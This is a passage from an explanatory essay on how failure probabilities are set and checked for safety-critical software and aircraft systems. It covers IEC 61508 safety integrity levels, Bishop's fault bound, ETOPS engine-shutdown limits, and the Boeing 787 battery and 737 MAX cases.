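The chance of failure is small if λ is very low, because the program will probably keep working, and also if λ is high, because an imperfect program would probably have failed the test already. The chance is highest when λ is about 0.72/t, where it is 2.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the assessor with no prior opinion. The table shows the same calculation for other priors and longer periods.

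| Belief before the test | Highest chance of failure in the next t hours | In the next 10t hours | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally plausible | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| 50% sure the program is perfect | 17% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% sure | 2.6% | 7.3% | 10% |
| 99% sure | 0.25% | 0.72% | 1% |

A program with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 9 per cent chance of failing at least once in a fleet's life of 90 million hours. An assessor who is 91 per cent sure that another program is perfect can claim the same chance of a failure-free lifetime without any testing. The two programs would differ in safety, because the second, if imperfect, might fail in its first month and again soon afterwards. Even so, the comparison makes certification before the first flight look more reasonable than the 3/T bound suggests.

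The 91 per cent is hard to justify. It has to come from experience with similar programs and the methods used to build them, and Littlewood and Strigini say the industry has failed to collect that evidence. Testing cannot supply the figure, because a clean run looks the same whether a program is perfect or has a very rare fault.

### A simple channel beside a complex one

*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* identifies a second use for this probability, in systems with two channels where either can prevent an accident. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel A, which probably contains faults, and a channel B simple enough that it might be perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, give the resulting bound:

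chance that both fail on a demand ≤ (chance that A fails) × (chance that B is imperfect)

If tests show that A fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and B has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000. Confirming that figure directly would take 300,000 demands without a failure.

Multiplying the probabilities is safer here than with two ordinary programs, which tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. B's perfection, by contrast, does not vary from one input to the next. The bound also makes the worst-case assumption that B, if imperfect, fails whenever A does.

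The assessor's uncertainty about the two numbers can reintroduce dependence, as Littlewood and Rushby recognised. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared specification is badly confused. If it is, A fails on one demand in 100 and B has a one-in-ten chance of being imperfect. Otherwise, A fails on one demand in 10,000 and B has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the two averages gives about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, but the correct figure is about 10⁻⁴, more than eight times higher. Littlewood and Rushby show that an assessor can allow for this conservatively by estimating just three quantities. They also extend the method to channels that act when they should not, and to aircraft systems in which a simple monitor watches a complex program.

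### Proof

A mathematical proof is the most direct evidence that a small program is perfect. Formal methods (techniques for proving that a program meets a precise specification) cover every input, including those too rare to appear in a test. Rushby describes the probability of perfection as a way to connect these proofs of correctness to the reliability figures used for whole systems. This probability is less than 1 even for a proved program, because the specification may be wrong, the proof tool may have a fault, or the computer may not behave as the proof assumes. Rushby suggests that assessors list these hazards and give each a weight.

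Daniels and Tudor think that proof has become practical enough to be the main alternative to statistics. They cite a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick in which researchers put 48 errors into automotive software designs. Human reviewers, a commercial verification tool and Modelworks, a formal tool made by Tudor's company, each found all 48, but Modelworks took 60 to 80 per cent less time and found one more error that nobody had planted. The trial is better evidence that Modelworks saves time than that it finds every error, since it could not show how many errors all three methods missed. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that nobody keeps count of how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, which is the figure an assessor would most want.

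### Whether software has a failure rate at all

In the early 2020s, some engineers argued publicly that statistics has no place in judging software. Tudor (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, called it "nonsense" to say that software has a reliability in the way hardware does. Daniels and Tudor set out the argument in detail in January 2022. They object to treating runs of a program as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same chance of failure each time.

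One of their examples is a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run. After 65,535 successes, the 3/T bound would put the chance of failure below one in 20,000, yet the next run is certain to fail. Another program, which can't handle 29 February, starts on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without trouble and fails on 29 February 2020.

Ladkin replied in July 2022 that neither example satisfies the conditions for a Bernoulli process. If each run starts with the counter where the last run left it, the runs are not independent, so the bound never applied. Engineers can make them independent by resetting the program's memory before each run, as with the nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown device he describes. In the second example, the date is an input and the test included no leap day. Littlewood and Strigini call that a textbook sampling mistake, and say that statisticians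 have long had methods for programs with memory.

Daniels and Tudor also argue that running a million copies for an hour each is not equivalent to running one copy for a million hours. Ladkin disagrees, at least for trials that each start afresh. A program that fails after 100 hours of continuous running would pass every one-hour test, so Daniels and Tudor are right about a system that operators leave switched on for weeks. If operators restart the system before every flight, many flights are a fair test of it.

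The replies are right about the mathematics, but the examples point to a practical difficulty. Engineers who don't know about a counter won't think to reset it, just as the radar's makers didn't think to test it without GPS. Engineers need to understand the design well to justify the statistics, and much of that understanding comes from the kind of development work that Daniels and Tudor prefer. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumptions may hold for a simple interlock with no memory. Their case for DO-178 also rests on 30 years of service, which, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, is a statistical argument.

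Both sides agree that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ before a system enters service. They disagree more about modest targets, where rejecting statistical evidence has a drawback. Ladkin describes a company whose sensors predate IEC 61508 and have had no software-caused failures in decades. He reads the standard as requiring the company to rewrite the software before using the sensors in a new safety-critical application, even though the new software would have no operating record.

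Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, had already taken a position between the two in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. Ashmore argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Jones (2022), in *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*, wrote "It's opinions all the way down" and doubted that anyone could yet say which statistical techniques suit software, because there was too little data on how it fails in practice.

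## Safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, 1987 to the present

British safety officials at first avoided the problem of measuring software by not asking for a failure rate. Chemical plants had long used computers for control, but relied on relief valves and relay circuits for protection because engineers doubted that computers were reliable enough. That began to change in the 1980s. HSE consulted on draft guidance for computer-based safety systems in August 1984 (Bell, 1986, *Guidance on the Use of Programmable Electronic Systems*). It published its guidelines in 1987 (Brazendale, 1995, *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*).

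Brazendale and Lloyd, in *The Design and Validation of Software Used in Control Systems*, describe the kind of accident that worried HSE. Programmers at a chemical plant were told to make the computer respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving all the controls as they were. The computer detected low oil in a gearbox just after reactant had gone into the reactor, so it sounded the alarm and left the cooling water at a low setting. While the operators investigated the gearbox, the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. The computer had done what the instructions required, so no calculation from the failure rates of its parts would have predicted the accident.

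HSE classed software failures as systematic, and the prevailing view was that such failures could not be treated probabilistically. HSE introduced a "level of safety integrity" as an alternative to a probability (Bishop, 2005, *SILs and Software*). Designers were to analyse the hazards, identify the systems that protected against them, choose a level of integrity, design to it and check the result. For software, HSE supplied 16 checklists with more than 100 questions, such as whether someone other than the specification's authors had checked it against the users' requirements.

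HSE next planned a set of levels for software, each with its own development methods. Level 1 was then the highest. A developer could reach a level in more than one way, for example by writing the specification mathematically or, if the program was small enough, by testing every path through it. Brazendale and Lloyd invited comments on whether there should be three levels or four, and on how to match a probability of failure to a development method.

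### Two scales of numbers

IEC decided the number of levels first. By 1995 its draft standard, then numbered 1508, had four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 now the highest, and a band of failure probabilities for each. *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) sets out the two scales in the 2010 edition. The last column below converts the hourly rates into years of continuous running.

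| Level | Average probability of a dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures on the hourly scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

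*Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) explains that the hourly figures are 10,000 times smaller because a year has about 10,000 hours. The two scales therefore roughly agree for a function that faces one demand a year. The draft that Brazendale described in 1995 still gave the second scale per year.

In its 2025 draft of a third edition, IEC says its lower limits of 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour are what designers can currently achieve with relatively complex systems, and accepts that simple ones may do better. Brazendale gave a slightly different explanation in 1995, writing that common-cause and other systematic failures limit how good a protection system can be, and that the drafters saw great danger in "the numbers game". Unlike the Concorde calculation, neither explanation starts from an accident rate.

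### Choosing and meeting a level

IEC leaves it to each country's law and each plant's owner to decide how often an accident is tolerable. Suppose the control system of a storage tank lets the level rise too high about once in ten years, and the owner can tolerate one explosion from this cause in 20,000 years. An automatic shutdown then has to limit its failures to:

(1 ÷ 20,000 years) ÷ (1 ÷ 10 years) = 5 × 10⁻⁴ per demand

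This is between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the shutdown needs SIL 3. But meeting SIL 3 is not enough. A shutdown with a probability of failure just under 10⁻³ would qualify, yet it would allow an explosion about once in 10,000 years, twice as often as the owner can tolerate.

Other protection can reduce the level needed. If a relief valve would independently prevent 99 explosions out of 100, the shutdown could fail on one demand in 20, which requires only SIL 1. The owner has less freedom in estimating the demand rate. Under the 1995 draft, the owner could assume that a control system would place demands on its protection less often than once in ten years only if engineers had developed the control system to the standard as well.

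Redmill points out a conflict with British law, which requires owners to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The owner of the tank might find during design that a cheap second sensor would make explosions ten times rarer. The law might then require the sensor, even though the shutdown already met the level the owner set at the start.

To check a design against its level, engineers need to know how often its parts fail and how often someone tests them. Suppose the shutdown depends on one part that has 10⁻⁶ undetected dangerous failures per hour, and mechanics test it once a year. Just after a test, the part is known to be working. Just before the next, the chance that it has failed is about 10⁻⁶ × 8,766, or 8.8 × 10⁻³. The average over the year is half of this:

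10⁻⁶ × 8,766 ÷ 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³

This is in the SIL 2 band, but almost nine times the tank's target. The owner could meet the target by testing the part every six weeks, or by fitting two such parts, either of which can shut the plant down, and testing both once a year. With two parts, the average falls to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ if 5 per cent of failures have a shared cause. However, Bell, who chaired an IEC working group on functional safety, notes that using two parts causes more false shutdowns.

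If the same part controlled the speed of a machine that runs all day, engineers would use the hourly scale, and 10⁻⁶ per hour is only SIL 1. Yearly tests wouldn't help, because a failure could cause harm long before the next test. The two scales are easy to mix up. In one example, Redmill multiplies two hourly rates, but their product is not an hourly rate.

A SIL therefore applies to a function in a particular use. Redmill objects to phrases like "a SIL 3 pump" because the same pump might be adequate in one plant and dangerous in another.

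### Methods in place of measurements

The calculation for the tank covers only random hardware failures. For software, IEC 61508 instead grades development techniques at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. The techniques include coding standards, modular design and formal methods. According to Redmill, SIL 1 calls for sound basic practice, such as documented and repeatable development, thorough checking and an independent assessment, and higher levels call for more rigour.

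IEC still accepts in its 2025 draft that nobody can generally quantify the probability of systematic failures. But unlike DO-178, IEC 61508 lets a developer who has met all the requirements claim that a function achieves its numerical target. The maker of the tank's shutdown system could therefore calculate the probability of hardware failure, follow the SIL 3 methods for the software and claim a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴ per demand, even if nobody had estimated how often the software fails.

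Redmill and Bishop both object that no evidence supports this step. Redmill describes the choice of methods for each level as a value judgement, and argues that good methods do not necessarily achieve the rate. Even if they did, nobody could prove it for the lowest rates. He cites Hamilton and Rees, who warn that it is tempting to conclude that a system is SIL 3 because the customer asked for SIL 3 and the developer followed the SIL 3 process. Bishop finds "no technical basis" for the link between techniques and failure rates, and thinks it could hold only on average. The IEC doesn't claim to have measured the link, and bases the requirements on industrial experience and judgement.

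The link between prescribed methods and failure rates looks even weaker in railway standards. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, notes that the European standard for railway software prescribes the same methods for SIL 3 as for SIL 4, and the same for SIL 1 as for SIL 2. The permitted failure rates for SIL 3 and SIL 4 differ by a factor of ten, so the methods cannot determine which of the two bands a program falls into.

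Short, a retired engineer, also tried to find out whether SIL 4 railway equipment achieves its rate, which he says had begun as expert opinion. He counted about 710 million hours of operation for four types of signal interlocking, which prevents conflicting train movements, and for control units on trains. He found no accidents caused by this equipment. Assuming one accident, to be cautious, gave a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. (The 3/T bound, at 95 per cent confidence, would be three times higher.)

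But SILs limit dangerous failures, and most of these do not cause an accident. For example, a signal may wrongly show green when no other train is near. Short had almost no data on such failures, so he used British records of trains passing red signals, in which about one in 500 potentially dangerous cases led to an accident. Assuming 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident, he estimated 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, which is the SIL 2 band.

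This doesn't show that the equipment failed to meet SIL 4, because Short could not count most of the equipment in service. When he guessed the missing hours, the estimate fell to about 10⁻⁸, the boundary of SIL 4. The result depends mainly on that guess and on the comparison with red signals. Railway companies probably have the records to replace both, but Short doubts that they will publish them.

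### Bishop's bound

Bishop proposed a way to connect software faults to failure rates. Suppose a program starts a test with N faults, and developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. After T hours, the program's failure rate is at most:

N ÷ (eT)

Here e is about 2.718. A fault that causes failures at rate r stays hidden throughout the test with probability e^(−rT), so it contributes r × e^(−rT) on average to the failure rate afterwards. This contribution is small if r is high, because the test will almost certainly reveal the fault, and also if r is very low, because the fault rarely causes a failure. It is greatest when r is 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), so the total for N faults cannot exceed N/(eT). If developers wait for several failures before they fix a fault, the bound rises in proportion to that number. The bound holds only if the program's pattern of use stays the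 same throughout.

Bishop used the bound to calculate the maximum number of dangerous faults a program could have at the start of a 10,000-hour test and still be certain to meet each safety integrity level.

| Level | Highest rate allowed, per hour | Dangerous faults allowed, on average | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.27 | 73% |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.027 | 97.3% |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0027 | 99.73% |
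| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0003 | 99.97% |

An average of less than one dangerous fault means that the program will probably have none. So even at the lowest level, the developer needs good evidence that the program is free of them. The average must be ten times lower at each further level. Bishop considers this some justification for the extra methods IEC 61508 requires, although nobody knows how many faults those methods remove.

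Bishop then applied the bound to a real safety-related system that he did not name. Its developers had written 200,000 lines of new code with a process that complied with SIL 1. They found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. From the trend in discoveries, Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained at the start of final testing, which lasted 1,060 hours. The lower bound on the time between dangerous failures was 2,880 hours if one fault remained and 1,440 hours if two did, but SIL 1 requires 100,000 to 1,000,000 hours.

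The equipment later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. Users found seven other faults, or about one failure every 430 hours, which was three to six times better than the bound predicted for failures of all kinds. This worst-case bound was therefore pessimistic, and the program may have met SIL 1, but 3,000 hours is too short a run to tell. A program that barely met SIL 1 would have had a 97 per cent chance of running that long without a dangerous failure, but one that failed dangerously every 2,880 hours on average would still have had a 35 per cent chance. The case does show that developers can follow the prescribed process and still have evidence for only about a thirtieth of the time between dangerous failures that SIL 1 requires. The system met its own safety requirements anyway, because other measures limited the harm from dangerous failures.

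Bishop also objects that IEC's methods take no account of the size of a program. A process that leaves three faults in 1,000 lines might leave 3,000 in a million lines. He calculates that a 10,000-line program from the same developers would have started final testing with about 0.05 dangerous faults. The program would satisfy SIL 1 after a 10,000-hour test, but after 1,060 hours the bound would still be slightly too high.

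### Levels as degrees of rigour

Redmill thinks SILs are useful if engineers treat them as instructions about how carefully to work. Rigorous development is expensive, and a company that spent as much on a minor alarm as on a reactor's emergency shutdown would have less to spend on the shutdown. Fowler likewise describes the levels as a way to gain confidence appropriate to the risk, and The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* presents the standard as a benchmark for managing risks proportionately.

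Some evidence supports requiring rigour in development. HSE analysed 34 incidents involving control systems and found that, in 60 per cent of them, the cause of the failure was present before the system entered use. Brazendale traces most of the failures to inadequate specifications, though he warns that the sample is too small to be statistically significant. Reviewers may catch a bad specification early in a project, but testers who check the finished program against the same specification probably won't.

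But this defence requires only that the levels be ranked, not that they have failure rates. In 1994 the British motor industry's software guidelines set five levels according to how hard a vehicle would be to control after a failure. They described the acceptable failure rate at each level in words, such as "extremely improbable", because nobody could measure low software failure rates with confidence. Redmill sees some value in IEC's numbers, since they give engineers in different industries a common reference and might become testable later. For now, the tank's owner can justify using stricter methods for the shutdown than for a minor alarm, but cannot justify using 5 × 10⁻⁴ to calculate how often the tank will explode.

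Bishop suggested a separate name for the level of a piece of software, so that people would not confuse it with the failure rate of the whole safety function. The IEC's draft third edition goes some way towards this by distinguishing more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that its developers have achieved.

### The third edition

The 2010 edition was still current in early October 2026. IEC circulated the draft of Part 1 for a vote in February 2025, and on 29 May 2026 it registered Part 2, which covers hardware, for final approval. Voting on Part 1 is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027.

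IEC says Part 7 will have a revised annex on equipment "proven in use". This could matter to companies like Ladkin's sensor maker, whose software predates the standard but has worked well for decades. The 2025 draft of Part 1 covers artificial intelligence for the first time, and sorts AI software into three classes. The standard applies unchanged to class I, and to class II with extra requirements from a separate specification. For class III, IEC says only that SILs can apply to the hardware that runs the software.

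The three schemes differ mainly in how they treat software. The FAA and the Department of Defense exclude software from their probability figures, while the IEC allows a developer to claim a figure for a function that depends on software.

| | Civil aviation (25.1309) | MIL-STD-882E | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Average probability per flight hour | Each programme chooses | Failures per demand or per hour |
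| Width of a band | Two powers of ten | One to three powers of ten | One power of ten |
| Lowest band | 10⁻⁹ or less | Below 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand, or 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Stated justification | A tenth of the 1960s accident rate, divided among 100 failure conditions; the FAA considers the resulting safety record acceptable | Revision D calls the levels arbitrary and uses them to rank hazards | The limits reflect what complex systems can achieve at present; the methods rest on experience and judgement |
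| Software | DO-178 objectives, with no failure rate | A criticality index sets the analysis required, with no failure rate | Methods depend on the SIL, and a developer who meets every requirement may claim the target rate |

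## What fleet records show about predicted failure rates, 1985 to the present

Engineers set all the targets described so far before the equipment enters service. Once a fleet has flown for a few years, anyone with its records can check a prediction by multiplying the predicted rate by the total flight hours and comparing the result with the number of recorded events. If engineers predicted 10⁻⁵ events per flight hour and the fleet has flown 3 million hours, there should have been about 30 events. A count of 27 or 34 would be consistent with the prediction, but a count of 60 would mean the predicted rate was almost certainly too low.

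This check works less well for rarer events. The table below uses an imaginary fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. A "suspicious count" is one that the fleet would have less than a 5 per cent chance of reaching if the prediction were right. The last column shows how much too low a prediction must be for the fleet to have a 95 per cent chance of reaching that count.

| Predicted rate, per flight hour | Time in service | Events expected | Suspicious count | Error the fleet would reliably reveal |
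|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 year | 30 | 40 | 1.7 times too low |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10 years | 3 | 7 | 4 times too low |
| 10⁻⁹ | 30 years | 0.09 | 2 | 53 times too low |

With records from a large fleet, analysts can therefore closely check a predicted failure rate of 10⁻⁵ within a year and roughly check one of 10⁻⁷ within a decade. If the prediction for a single failure condition is 10⁻⁹, it could be 50 times too low and the aircraft might be retired before anyone could be sure of the error.

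### Engine shutdowns far from an airport

Engines shut down in flight often enough for regulators to set a target and measure whether airlines meet it. If a twin-engine airliner loses an engine over an ocean, it has to reach an airport on the remaining engine, so regulators limit how far away the nearest airport may be. In 1985 the FAA began allowing longer distances under a programme called ETOPS, now short for "extended operations". The permitted distance depends partly on how often the engines have shut down in service.

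The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) gives limits of about 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours (5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour) for routes up to 120 minutes from an airport, and 0.02 (2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour) for routes up to 180 minutes away. The FAA normally wants at least 250,000 engine-hours of service before it evaluates a combination of aircraft and engine. At the stricter limit, that much flying should produce five shutdowns. A combination with twice the permitted rate would have only about a 7 per cent chance of recording five or fewer, so a record that low is fairly good evidence that the true rate is less than twice the limit.

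The FAA monitors the worldwide shutdown rate after it gives approval. If the rate rises above the target, the FAA asks the manufacturers how they will reduce it. It can also issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct a fault, or withdraw the approval. It can act even if no single cause of the shutdowns is unsafe, because many small causes can add up to an unacceptable rate.

Each airline also has to watch its own engines. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS* sets thresholds for an airline's average over the past 12 months:

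| Longest permitted distance from an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours that trigger a review |
|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | More than 0.05 |
| Over 120 and up to 180 minutes (207 in the North Pacific) | More than 0.03 |
| Beyond that | More than 0.02 |

An airline that exceeds its threshold must review its operations for common causes and systemic errors, and must report its findings and any corrective action to the FAA within 30 days. It does not automatically lose its approval. This is sensible because a small airline can exceed the threshold by chance. An airline with ten twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulates 80,000 engine-hours a year. Three shutdowns in that time would put it at 0.0375 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the threshold for 180-minute routes. Even if the airline's true rate were half the threshold, it would have a 12 per cent chance of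 three or more shutdowns in a given year.

The measured rates are around 10⁻⁵, but the event that matters, the loss of both engines, has to be much rarer. A rough calculation shows how the two are connected. If each engine shuts down at a rate λ and the nearest airport is t hours away, the chance per flight hour that one engine stops and the other then stops before landing is about:

2λ × λt = 2λ²t

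With λ at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and t at three hours, this is 2.4 × 10⁻⁹. The true figure should be lower, because an aircraft spends only part of each flight that far from an airport. The risk rises with the square of the shutdown rate but in proportion to the distance, so an aircraft whose engines shut down half as often could fly four times as far from an airport at the same risk.

This calculation assumes that the two engines fail independently, which nobody can measure at these rates. The rules are therefore meant to protect independence directly, by preventing a technician from making the same mistake on both engines, such as fitting the wrong seal. An airline may not maintain both engines during the same visit if a mistake could disable them. If it can't avoid this, it must use a different technician for each engine or have a second qualified person directly supervise the one who does both. Someone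 must then test the work on the ground and, where the airline's programme requires it, in flight.

### The Boeing 787 battery

Boeing told the FAA in 2004 that it planned to use large lithium-ion batteries in the 787. Airlines had little experience with them, so Boeing had to predict their failure rate from other evidence.

On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston, and a mechanic found flames at the battery that starts its auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. The aircraft had flown only 169 hours. Nine days later, the crew of an All Nippon Airways 787 received a battery warning, noticed an unusual smell and made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, Japan. Four passengers suffered minor injuries in the evacuation. In both cases a battery cell had overheated and vented, meaning it burst open and released hot gas and electrolyte.

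Boeing had predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. According to the NTSB, the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed. The expected number of events was therefore:

10⁻⁷ × 52,000 ≈ 0.005

If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more events so soon would have been about 1 in 74,000. Even at 68 times the predicted rate, it would have been only 5 per cent.

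GS Yuasa, which made the cells, based the prediction on about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, among which it knew of no failures. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) explains that the company calculated a failure rate from this record at 60 per cent confidence, then adjusted it for cell size. At that confidence, the upper bound after T hours without a failure is about 0.92/T, compared with 3/T at 95 per cent. Using 95 per cent would have made the prediction about three times as high, but the observed rate was nearly 400 times the prediction.

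The prediction was weak because it assumed that a cell in an aircraft would fail about as often as a cell in a factory. The NTSB accepted that GS Yuasa's method was normal for parts that work under similar stress, but found no documented comparison of how the two kinds of cell would be used. During development, a 787 battery caught fire on a test charger in November 2006, and a cell vented during another test in July 2009. Engineers changed the design after each event, but still based the predicted rate on the industrial cells.

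Boeing also underestimated how much harm one bad cell could do. It classed smoke without fire as hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷, and smoke with fire as catastrophic, with a limit of 10⁻⁹. Its analysts concluded that only overcharging could start a fire, so they focused on preventing overcharging. They assumed that a short circuit inside a cell would make only that cell vent.

Their main evidence was a 2006 test in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell. The neighbouring cells grew hotter but did not vent. However, the test battery was an early version, it was cooler than the maximum operating temperature, and it had no ground wire (an electrical connection to the aircraft's structure). After the incidents, Japanese investigators ran three nail tests on 787 batteries. Overheating spread to other cells in both grounded batteries but not in the ungrounded one.

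The fault tree that the Japanese board examined did not include heat spreading from cell to cell. Leaving an event out of a fault tree has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

Having two batteries may have reduced the attention each received. The 787 uses the same model of battery for its main supply and for starting the auxiliary power unit. The FAA's Seattle office regarded the battery as a redundant system, so the agency did not list it as a critical component, and its automated process for choosing which suppliers to inspect did not select GS Yuasa. The two batteries that failed in January 2013 were a main battery and an auxiliary power unit battery.

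The FAA grounded the American fleet on 16 January and allowed the aircraft to return in April with a modified battery inside a steel enclosure that vents overboard. In January 2014 a cell vented in another 787, at Narita. This time the other seven cells produced a normal voltage, and the enclosure kept the electrolyte out of the cabin. The fleet had flown nearly 250,000 hours by then, roughly 200,000 of them since the first two events. One event in that time suggests a rate about 50 times the original prediction, though a single event gives only a loose estimate. The new design clearly reduced the harm from a failed cell, but there is much less evidence that it made cell failures rare.

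All three batteries failed in January. The Japanese board thinks cold may have contributed, although three cases are too few to be sure. If cold did contribute, the chance of failure per flight hour would be higher in winter than the yearly average.

Boeing's error became apparent within 16 months of the first delivery only because it was so large. If cells had vented five times as often as predicted, the first event would have come after about 2 million flight hours on average, and a single event by then would have been consistent with the original prediction.

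### The Boeing 737 MAX

A prediction can be right about how often equipment fails but wrong about how pilots will respond. Manufacturers may assume that pilots will correct a fault they can recognise, and this assumption can change the severity of a failure condition as well as its probability. A fault that may be major if pilots correct it, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, may be catastrophic if they don't. It must then be 10,000 times rarer, and no single failure may cause it.

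The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on one sensor's reading. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and counter it quickly, and classed the failure as major in normal flight. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false sensor reading made the software push the nose down repeatedly while the crews were also dealing with other warnings. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

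Suppose a fault of this kind occurs at exactly the limit for a major failure condition, and pilots fail to correct it one time in ten, as HSE's rule of thumb for well-designed systems would suggest. The aircraft then crashes at a rate of:

10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour

This is 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, even though the sensor fails no more often than its maker predicted. The analysts compared a reasonable probability with the wrong limit, so narrower bands or better sensor data would not have helped.

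In 2020 Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly. The FAA included this instruction in its 2024 guidance, where it tells manufacturers to check with pilots and human factors specialists that crews will recognise a fault and respond in time. Manufacturers must also consider what happens if a pilot does the wrong thing or nothing. If the crew cannot be expected to cope, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. An analyst can still treat the pilots' response as certain once the specialists are satisfied.

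Comparing an airline's records with the safety assessment could reveal a mistaken assumption about pilots before it led to a crash. Pilots often recover from faults, and each recovery shows how long they took and what confused them. Vincent wrote in 2021 that no systematic process checked whether the assumptions in a safety assessment remained valid throughout an aircraft type's life. Investigators might revisit the assessment after an accident, but nobody had to do so before one. Vincent proposed a permanent process that would use the large amounts of data from modern aircraft. This seems a good use of the data, since a fleet may have hundreds of minor faults for every accident.

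### Testing the values from the 1960s

Fleet records can test part of the FAA's claim that Concorde's probability values have proved acceptable in service. If the 27,012 commercial jets that Daniels and Tudor counted each fly 3,000 hours a year, they fly about 81 million hours in total. The British regulators' limit of one system-caused catastrophe in 10 million hours would allow about eight such accidents a year.

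The actual record is much better. In recent years, commercial jets have usually had only a few fatal accidents a year worldwide, from all causes. If there were four a year and system failures caused a tenth of them, the rate for system failures would be about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one-twentieth of the allowance. If system failures caused all four, the rate would be half the allowance.

The FAA is therefore right that aircraft designed under its rules have met the overall target. The record provides much less evidence about whether each failure condition meets the limit of 10⁻⁹. If system failures are 20 times rarer than the British regulators allowed, there may be far fewer than 100 catastrophic conditions on each aircraft, or most of them may be well below the limit, and the accident total would be the same in both cases.

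The average accident rate can also be low even when one design exceeds its limit. Suppose one failure condition on one type of aircraft has a probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, ten times the limit. A fleet of 1,000 such aircraft would have one accident from this cause about every 33 years, and the difference would not be noticeable in the worldwide total.

If system failures cause accidents at a twentieth of the permitted rate, something other than the limit must be keeping the rate that low. Possible reasons include the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic and the practice of correcting faults after accidents.

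The FAA gives experience priority over calculation when relevant experience shows that a failure condition can occur. A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is then not enough to call the condition extremely improbable, so a single event in service can be enough to reject the analysis. Years without an event cannot confirm the calculated probability, however.

### Long service and slow change

The sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that a new airliner deserves trust mainly because it resembles older ones with long service records, rather than because of calculated failure rates. In his view, engineers cannot establish a failure rate near 10⁻⁹ from tests or models, because both depend on judgments about which conditions matter. He thinks airliners are very safe because manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly them for an enormous number of hours, and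 investigators keep finding causes of accidents that nobody had foreseen.

The 787 battery fits this argument. Boeing replaced a familiar technology with a new one, and the calculation meant to make up for the missing experience was wrong by a factor of hundreds. Flight 232 fits it too, since manufacturers learned from the crash that three hydraulic systems could fail together.

The Boeing 777 is a partial exception to Downer's account. With this aircraft, the FAA introduced a way to approve long flights far from an airport without the usual service record. The manufacturer had to show that the new design did not have the flaws that had caused trouble in earlier aircraft, pass demanding tests on the ground and in flight, and run a system for reporting and correcting problems that continued after the aircraft entered service. Regulators can therefore accept other evidence in place of years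 of flying, but much of that evidence consisted of lessons from older aircraft.

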